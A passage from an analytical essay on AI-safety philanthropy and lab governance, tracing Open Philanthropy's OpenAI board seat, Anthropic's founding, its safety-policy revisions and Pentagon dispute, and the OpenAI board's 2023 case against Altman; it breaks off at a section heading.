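Some observers thought Open Philanthropy had found a bargain. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so $30 million looked like 3% of its eventual funds in return for a seat on a small board. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman argued instead that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which would make the endorsement very noticeable.

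Readers raised several objections with him. One asked why OpenAI would need anybody's endorsement when it had famous founders, plenty of funding and all the talent it wanted. This reader suggested that perhaps OpenAI valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat to make it easier to refuse other organisations that wanted one. Another pointed out that pledges are not cash, and that $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend.

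Hoffman replied that the last objection did not remove the problem. Either the grant made little difference to OpenAI's budget and was mostly an endorsement, or it made a large difference and helped a lab he thought was making AI more dangerous. He was less worried about readers who already followed AI safety than about people who would come to the field a year later, looking for somewhere to work or donate. They would see that the field's main funder had backed OpenAI without speaking out about its problems, and would assume that the experts agreed.

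Hoffman was probably right that endorsement was part of the exchange. Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would give safety work more legitimacy, so each side stood to gain from the other's reputation. Open Philanthropy also wanted safety-minded researchers to have better careers in industry. If more of them joined OpenAI, they would strengthen its safety work and perhaps also its ability to build powerful AI.

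One later defender of the grant, who suspected it might be the best Open Philanthropy ever made, still thought this effect on people mattered much more than the money. The defender guessed, without a calculation, that staff motivated by effective altruism had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not responsible for most of them being at OpenAI.

### How much difference the money made

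The reader who distinguished pledges from cash had a good point, because OpenAI later said that its nonprofit had received about $130 million in total donations, far less than the $1 billion pledged. By that figure, Open Philanthropy supplied about 23% of the money, which is hard to dismiss as nominal.

A critic in a later discussion offered a simple way to think about the effect. Imagine that each research project costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract much larger investors. With $100 million, OpenAI could run 100 projects, and its chance of at least one breakthrough would be

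1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With another $30 million, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. If OpenAI had actually had the full $1 billion, its chance would already have been over 99.99% and the grant would have added almost nothing. The 1% is invented, and real projects build on one another, so the example shows only that the grant mattered more if OpenAI was short of cash.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have provided the $30 million. Moskovitz disputed this in replies on an online forum for effective altruists. He was not neutral, since the grant came largely from his own fortune, but he had reread some of the messages from 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is surely right, because OpenAI had already been running for more than a year. But most critics were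 concerned that the money might have helped OpenAI move faster.

Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. Other early donors might also have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed things down. This is plausible, because commercial investors would have brought more money and more pressure to produce something they could sell. But if the other donors had covered the gap, the grant would have had little effect on OpenAI's speed.

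Another participant asked why OpenAI would give up a valuable board seat if it could raise the money in other ways. Moskovitz answered that young organisations normally offer seats to major backers. He remembered Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not". If so, Altman did not feel he was giving up much, which fits the modest requests Karnofsky planned to make.

### Open Philanthropy's own test

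In 2017 Open Philanthropy said that when it looked back on the grant, it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and how far the two organisations still agreed about the main risks. Public evidence is much better on some of these questions than on others.

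Open Philanthropy was clearly right that OpenAI would be very important. It made the grant in 2017, when OpenAI had no product and DeepMind was much better known. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most capable language model available, and it remains one of the strongest labs in the world. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for the forecast even if the grant was a mistake.

The effect on OpenAI's activities is much harder to see. While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It also created its for-profit arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and began selling access to GPT-3. OpenAI has not published a record of how its directors argued or voted, so Karnofsky could have influenced any or none of these decisions. OpenAI did a good deal of alignment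 research in those years, but Amodei and Christiano were working on alignment there before he arrived.

Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure how much anyone could legally share, and thought it very difficult to show what a board would have done without one of its members. That is a fair point, since directors often influence decisions in conversation, before a vote. But the same defence could be made for a director who had achieved nothing, so it is not evidence of success.

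A participant in the same discussion remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. This account is second-hand and unspecific, and nobody outside can check it. It may be true, and if it is, the public will underrate what Karnofsky did.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with it. By the start of 2021, the Amodeis and several colleagues had left to found a competitor, Anthropic. The departure of the people at OpenAI whom Karnofsky knew best suggests that people who agreed early on about the dangers of AI could still disagree about how a lab should act on them.

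Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress was bad if nothing else changed, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have replaced it. He also treated the value of the grant as a separate question from whether OpenAI was good for the world, since much of the grant's purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. He did not identify a decision that had turned out differently because of the grant. Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, which is a reason to look for other support for his judgement.

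Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. In the deeper review, it would consider whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. As of July 2025, Open Philanthropy had added no findings to its account of the grant. The annual reviews may never have been meant for the public, but a published review, even with some details removed, would have given other donors their best chance to learn whether this kind of partnership worked.

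### The handover in 2021

Karnofsky stayed on the board after the grant's planned three years of payments had ended, so his seat did not depend on continued payments from it. Meanwhile the board grew. John Loeber reconstructed its membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. He found six directors at the end of 2017 and eight at the end of 2020. Will Hurd, a former congressman, became the ninth in May 2021, by which time Karnofsky's share of the vote had fallen from one in six to one in nine.

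Karnofsky left later that year, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped start Anthropic. OpenAI made no announcement at the time, and the exact date is unknown. Loeber found that OpenAI removed his name from its website between October and November.

On 8 September OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner had joined the board. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded with $55 million, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. The announcement included her old job but did not mention Karnofsky or a seat reserved for his organisation. OpenAI's tax filing for 2021 lists both Toner and Karnofsky, which shows only that each served at some point in the year.

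Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take his seat, based on her connection to Open Philanthropy and Loeber's impression that the seat was permanent. The Australian Financial Review reported in 2023 that Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, but it is doubtful that the seat was permanent. Open Philanthropy's published terms gave Karnofsky a place on the board without mentioning permanence or a right to choose his successor. One of Loeber's readers maintained that the arrangement had lasted only three years, in which case Karnofsky could recommend Toner but could not insist on her. Most likely, he proposed somebody he trusted and the other directors were happy to have her.

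Karnofsky had to leave the OpenAI board in 2021, while Altman, the leader he had set out to influence, was still in charge. The four steps from access to a kept promise therefore need to include another way influence can end, which is the departure of the person the leader trusts. The friendships and family ties that had helped to bring Open Philanthropy close to OpenAI also produced the conflict that forced Karnofsky to leave.

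Some people in the safety community later argued that Open Philanthropy's real mistake was failing to protect the board seat, which they considered one of the most valuable things the community had. A written right to appoint a director would have survived Karnofsky's marriage and his resignation. But it would have been a much bigger request than asking Altman to accept a weekly visitor who favoured alignment research, and he might well have refused. Open Philanthropy's best chance of getting it was probably in 2017, when OpenAI needed donors and had not yet taken money from Microsoft.

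As a fallback, a majority of OpenAI's directors could replace its chief executive, as Toner and three other directors tried to do in 2023. Karnofsky could not change OpenAI's course with his one vote, and he needed other directors' support to act against Altman. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were on the board throughout Karnofsky's time there.

By July 2025 Karnofsky was less enthusiastic about solving the problem through unusual corporate structures. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic that January to work on its safety policies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he recalled that around 2020 he had been "kind of desperate" for something that seemed solid, and had liked governance because it was hard to reverse. He still thought such structures were worth trying, but had come to see them as very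 risky because they could go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. He now preferred to develop safety measures that were practical and cheap enough for companies to adopt without much resistance.

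## The founding of Anthropic and its later record

When Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, Anthropic, which his wife Daniela Amodei had co-founded, was less than a year old. She, her brother Dario and several colleagues had worked alongside Sam Altman for years and had far more chances to persuade him than a part-time director did. They decided that persuasion was not working and started a company where they would make the decisions themselves. Founders don't need access to a leader or skill in persuading one, but they do have to keep their own promises when that becomes difficult.

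### Why they left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Daniela Amodei was its vice-president of safety and policy. Fortune noted in 2025 that both criticised Altman after they left. Much more came out in 2026. In March, Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* drew on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Kevin Roose published a report in the Atlantic based on more than 150 interviews. 龙 summarised the report in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

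The trouble began in 2017, when Musk was pulling back and OpenAI needed money. Greg Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence to governments. According to Hagey, Brockman had in mind the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Dario thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason. In an email that December, which Roose obtained, Dario warned that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told the Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling the technology to any country.

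Early in 2018 Dario agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman agreed. Dario then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Dario began recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him.

One entry concerned the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. During the talks over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Dario wanted to ensure that Microsoft could not veto a sale of OpenAI, because a sale was the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept the term. Because this dispute was about whether OpenAI could keep a safety promise after taking on a large investor, it is the best evidence that the split was about more than personalities.

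There was also a lot of personal conflict. Dario kept Brockman off the language-model project and was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were meeting Barack Obama without him. At another meeting, Altman accused Dario and his sister Daniela of organising complaints about him to the board, then denied having said so, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman went to Dario's house late in 2020 to ask him to stay, Dario demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Dario's safety concerns and his wish for more power are hard to separate, since he thought OpenAI would be safer if he had more say.

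Dario's public account is milder. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He said he had not left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling products. In a memo during his last weeks at OpenAI, he contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world through their products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers of AI and how to deal with them. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

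Before telling OpenAI, the group planned its exit in a private Slack group, where members discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they needed, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), which also relays Roose's reporting. The two sides negotiated how many employees could go, how long neither would poach from the other, and whether they could criticise each other in public. The group nicknamed these negotiations "The Divorce". Seven people announced their departure at a staff meeting in December 2020, and AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026) dates the new company's launch to four weeks later.

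Anthropic's founders could resign together if persuasion failed, and they used this power about as effectively as anyone could. OpenAI lost much of the team behind GPT-3. But the departures did not give OpenAI's remaining safety staff any more control over the company, and Altman no longer had to deal with some of his most senior critics.

### Money, staff and goodwill

Jaan Tallinn had known Dario through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had met him regularly at OpenAI. He got in touch as soon as he heard about the new company, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), and led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested, as did Dustin Moskovitz, by one account on Karnofsky's advice. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX,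 whose leaders were prominent donors to effective altruism, invested $500 million in non-voting shares.

Tallinn had doubts from the start. He was glad to see a lab focused on safety but told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed everyone up. He talked it over beforehand with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and expected owning shares to bias him in its favour.

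Tallinn asked for a director he trusted instead of a seat for himself. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. The founders gave up little control by agreeing, since one sympathetic director could not outvote them.

The network's help with recruitment may have mattered more than its money. 80,000 Hours recommended safety jobs at Anthropic, and well-known figures in the field encouraged engineers to apply. Some of those engineers would have been reluctant to work for a lab they thought was racing. Their trust in the founders made Anthropic better at both safety research and building powerful models.

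Anthropic's founders also tried to build some of their intentions into the company's structure. They made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. They then created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake who would gradually gain the power to choose most of the board. This went further than anything Open Philanthropy had obtained at OpenAI. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and critics complained that Anthropic had not published the full agreement. The trustees' choices for the board included Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who was known for building a large company rather than for work on AI risk.

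### The understanding about the frontier

Several people believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, meaning it would not release a model clearly more capable than any its competitors had released. Keeping this promise would have been expensive, because Anthropic would always have had to let somebody else sell the best product.

After talking to Dario, Moskovitz had the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, spoke to Dario at length in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train and study models as good as any in the world, but sell access only to second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. One critic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

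Others had a looser understanding of the company's intentions. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he had never thought, even before joining, that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. He had understood its approach as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. Other employees said the company had generally tried to show restraint at one time, but denied that this was ever an explicit policy.

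Anthropic never published such a promise. The closest it came was in March 2023, when it said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began releasing it once the gap between it and public models had narrowed. Dario also said on a podcast that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models much bigger than other labs' models.

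Anthropic's pitch to investors had a different emphasis. In a fundraising presentation that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, the company proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern pointed out that this does not strictly contradict what Dario had told him, because a lab could be far ahead in private while releasing weaker models. Still, investors seem unlikely to put billions into a company that had promised never to sell the best product.

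In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it set "new industry benchmarks". People who had relied on the supposed promise felt misled. Anthropic compared Claude mainly with the original GPT-4 and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 had scored higher on several tests, so Claude 3 may not have advanced the frontier by much. But Anthropic was now advertising itself as the leader, and its later releases clearly did advance the frontier. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models.

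Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people who remembered similar conversations, so Dario most likely did describe this as Anthropic's approach in 2022, and meant it. The company's behaviour at the time supports this. It had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic had held Claude back over safety concerns. Nobody knew how much money a chatbot could make until ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic's restraint faded over the next year and a half.

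The early investors could have asked for written terms in 2021, when the founders were choosing between backers. The founders might have refused, and later investors would have disliked such terms. Without them, people who thought they had a promise could only complain on internet forums, and they could not agree on what Dario had promised.

### The safety policy and its revisions

Anthropic did publish a different limit, the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they might do. If Anthropic did not have the right protections ready for the next level, it would stop training or refuse to release the model. The policy allowed Anthropic to lead the field as long as it had those protections in place.

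The policy influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks, which supports Dario's hope that a safety-minded lab could start a "race to the top". Paul Christiano, then a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, thought such policies made a pause more likely if protections fell behind. But he wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, because not all companies would adopt them and outsiders could not adequately oversee them.

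Anthropic loosened the policy as its models improved. In 2023 it had pledged to define each danger level before its models reached the level below it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with protections for the third level but had not publicly defined the fourth. A spokesperson said that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge to stop. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, told Time, in remarks that Futurism reproduced, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw little sense in one company binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time reported that the new policy kept a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe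 was significant.

Kaplan makes a serious argument that if the most careful lab stops alone, the others will continue and it will lose its influence over them. But Anthropic made the pledge in 2023 even though it had competitors then too. By 2026 it had far more to lose by stopping. Any lab can make the same argument about its rivals, so the argument gives none of them a point at which to stop. The new policy also relies more on Anthropic's published risk assessments, one of which METR found far from adequate in October 2026.

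Slowing down together would address Kaplan's objection, and Dario has publicly argued for it. He wrote that companies would need an exemption from competition law to coordinate on the pace of development, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Even leaders who agree about safety may therefore need a government's permission to act on that agreement.

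### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use in the same week that it gave up its pledge to stop. In November 2024 it had arranged with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and in 2025 it won a military contract worth up to $200 million. But it would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would accept no restrictions beyond those set by law.

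The government barred Anthropic from Pentagon business and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Altman announced that OpenAI had a deal for classified work. In a message to staff, which Hagey quotes, Dario called OpenAI "mendacious" and said he had often seen such behaviour from Altman.

Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear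 the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is the best evidence that it matters who runs a lab. Google faced a similar demand that spring and agreed to it, despite Turner's campaign and a public letter from its staff. Nobody had to run such a campaign at Anthropic, because its chief executive already shared the campaigners' view.

The refusal probably brought some benefits too. Hagey reports that Anthropic brands itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and standing up to the Pentagon suited that image. But its leaders still took a real risk, because they could not have known that this would make up for the lost contracts or that other customers would ignore the government's warning.

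They were also defending a limit on how customers could use Claude. Such a limit can reduce a lab's sales, but it does not stop the lab from training its next model. Anthropic kept that limit but gave way on how fast it developed models, where it could have lost its place among the leading labs by refusing.

### Lobbying and the draft federal bill

Anthropic's leaders have long said that governments should regulate AI, but their record on particular laws is more mixed. In 2024 Anthropic declined to support SB 1047, a California safety bill, in its original form. It objected to letting the state penalise companies for inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred, and argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. After legislators amended the bill, Dario told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, which was more support than OpenAI gave. The governor vetoed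 the bill.

In 2025 Dario publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic endorsed a narrower California transparency law. Critics noticed that he also wanted state laws to avoid being "overly prescriptive or burdensome", much the same complaint Anthropic had made about SB 1047.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to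 rewrite it.

With the court requirement, as with SB 1047, Anthropic wanted to limit what officials could do before a disaster was close. It may have judged that a modest bill could pass and a strong one could not. But Anthropic's leaders say that competition prevents them from stopping alone, which gives the company a particular reason to want a government that can stop everyone, and this draft would have made that difficult. Advocates changed Anthropic's position, at least on the wording about state laws, only after somebody leaked the text and they could criticise it in public.

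### What Anthropic now owes

By November 2026 Anthropic was publicly traded, and seven former OpenAI employees led one of the world's most valuable companies, according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026). Fortune reported that month that Anthropic's securities filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, the company took in $124 million, the full amount of Tallinn's round, about every 16 hours.

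The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so the commitments equal about

895 ÷ 68 ≈ 13 years

of revenue at that level. Revenue is growing very quickly, and Anthropic will not have to pay everything at once. But it has committed itself to spending that makes sense only if it keeps growing. A long pause, which would have disappointed a few patient investors in 2021, could now threaten its ability to pay its suppliers.

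Dario has been frank about such pressure. In a 2025 memo on taking investment from Gulf states, he told staff that the prospect of further investment could give investors "soft power" and make them harder to refuse. He proposed taking as much as possible without conditions and then holding firm against later pressure. His 2020 memo had called for a company that was three-quarters public good. That proportion can't be measured, but the filing describes a business with very little room to put its commercial side second.

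### Did the network pay for a faster race?

Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, argues that Anthropic's founders did more harm than their safety work could make up for. He says his case is one-sided. In his view, they sped up AI development twice, first by scaling language models at OpenAI and then by starting a company to compete with it.

Much of Ellen's evidence comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). In 2019 Dario argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He pushed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer from Microsoft, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published research on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more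 data, computing power and size. Competitors could see from this where to invest. Within months, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, sooner than Dario wanted.

Dario was therefore very persuasive inside OpenAI when he asked for something its leaders also wanted. His plan needed them to build the bigger model and then hold it back, but they agreed only to build it.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This is plausible because Google had the underlying technology and was slow to use it. But Sutskever and Alec Radford, the researcher behind the first GPT, were also central to this work, and OpenAI might have scaled up without Dario. Christiano has defended early scaling by arguing that if labs had waited while chips kept improving, they could later have made a much larger and more sudden jump. He guessed that avoiding this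 was worth more than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

All of this happened before Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of what their money did. Anthropic's later rivalry with OpenAI is more relevant. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) likewise suggests that the AI boom might have come later without this rivalry. If so, Anthropic added to the race even while it was holding Claude back, simply because OpenAI knew that Anthropic could release a product at any time.

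Tallinn answered this criticism on LessWrong. He said it was fair to ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it, but he did not think refusing would have stopped Anthropic, because its founders could easily have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thought they chose investors like him to keep the profit motive from dominating their early strategy. He said having such backers might also have helped them recruit, but he was unsure.

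He is probably right that the founders could have raised the money without him. They had just built GPT-3, and other people who left OpenAI later raised large sums from ordinary investors. But if the founders could easily replace his money, he could not have changed their plans by threatening to withhold it. His most plausible contribution was patience. Venture capitalists might have pressed Anthropic to sell Claude in the summer of 2022, and its first backers apparently did not. That advantage shrank as Google, Amazon and other large companies invested.

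Tallinn's other defence is that he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on making AI safer, and that his donations are worth most if AI advances quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes some of his donations, increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He conceded that his plan works badly if AI arrives before he can sell, because shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Anthropic's stock market listing should make its shares easier to sell.

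## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 16 November 2023, four OpenAI directors together replaced Sam Altman as chief executive, which Holden Karnofsky could not have done on his own. One of the four was Helen Toner, who had followed Karnofsky onto the board. Five days after they announced the decision, Altman had his job back and Toner was leaving the board.

Much of the evidence about that week comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The main participants testified under oath, but few of them were neutral. Musk ran a competing lab. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief scientist and chief technology officer, had each started an AI company, and Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. The jury rejected Musk's suit that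 May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

### Six directors and their powers

Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. Emails that OpenAI later published show that in November 2015, before the organisation launched, Altman planned to make Sutskever a director.

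The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, joined in 2018, as did Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and trustee of a charity at the centre of effective altruism. McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Toner joined in 2021. Only she and McCauley had close ties to the community that had hoped to make AI safer through personal trust.

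On paper the directors were very powerful. They ran the charity, the charity controlled the business, and Microsoft had no board seat despite investing $13 billion. A majority could dismiss the chief executive or remove another director without proving misconduct. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI also maintained that its board had this power.

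The four directors who dismissed Altman had a majority only because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. At the start of 2023, they would have needed a fifth vote. Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies, all left during the year, and the remaining directors disagreed for months about how to replace them.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

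### The complaints against Altman

Toner testified that directors often heard about important developments late or not at all. They learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). This would have seemed less serious in November 2022 than it does now, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and few of its staff expected it to become so popular. But beyond any one omission, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

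McCauley gave similar evidence. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. Her phrase "toxic culture of lying" was the one most often repeated afterwards, and Atkins (2026) used it in the headline of *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. She meant that other people at OpenAI had started to copy Altman. She also worried that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher" while the nonprofit's directors depended on the chief executive to tell them what the business was doing.

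Murati supplied many of the details. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared it with him. She described constant panic, changing priorities and pressure to do everything fast. By her account, OpenAI's top goal was $100 million in revenue and Altman did not mind how the company reached it. At the trial, Murati stood by these criticisms but called them "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

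One of her allegations did directly concern safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had agreed that one model could skip this review, and that she believed he was not telling the truth. The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released shortly before the dismissal. Musk's lawyer described a similar version of events to Schizer, who said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

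### Sutskever's 52-page memo

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever began to share his concerns with Toner, and then with D'Angelo and McCauley. He had not been close to Toner or McCauley and said he had not dealt with either of them often that year. After some discussion, one or more of the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

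Sutskever sent three board members a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He did not send the memo to the whole board because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

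Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that he had done little to check her information. He had written that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but his source was Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to the company lawyer whose views Altman had supposedly misrepresented, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not talked to several of the people he named, he answered that it had not occurred to him.

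Some of the memo concerned old quarrels rather than safety. Dario Amodei had set conditions for staying at OpenAI, including control of all research and Brockman's dismissal. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them, and he criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Amodei had also accused Altman of misleading him, so both senior colleagues had come to distrust Altman despite disagreeing with each other.

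The directors could have hired a law firm to check the memo before they voted. Sutskever suggested people for them to interview, but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. In his deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors who dismissed Altman probably also feared losing their majority. That October, Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her removal with Altman, and at one point expressed support for it. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the board would have split three to three. A slow investigation would have been fairer and more convincing, but Altman might have found out about it and regained a director's support.

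### From the vote to Altman's return

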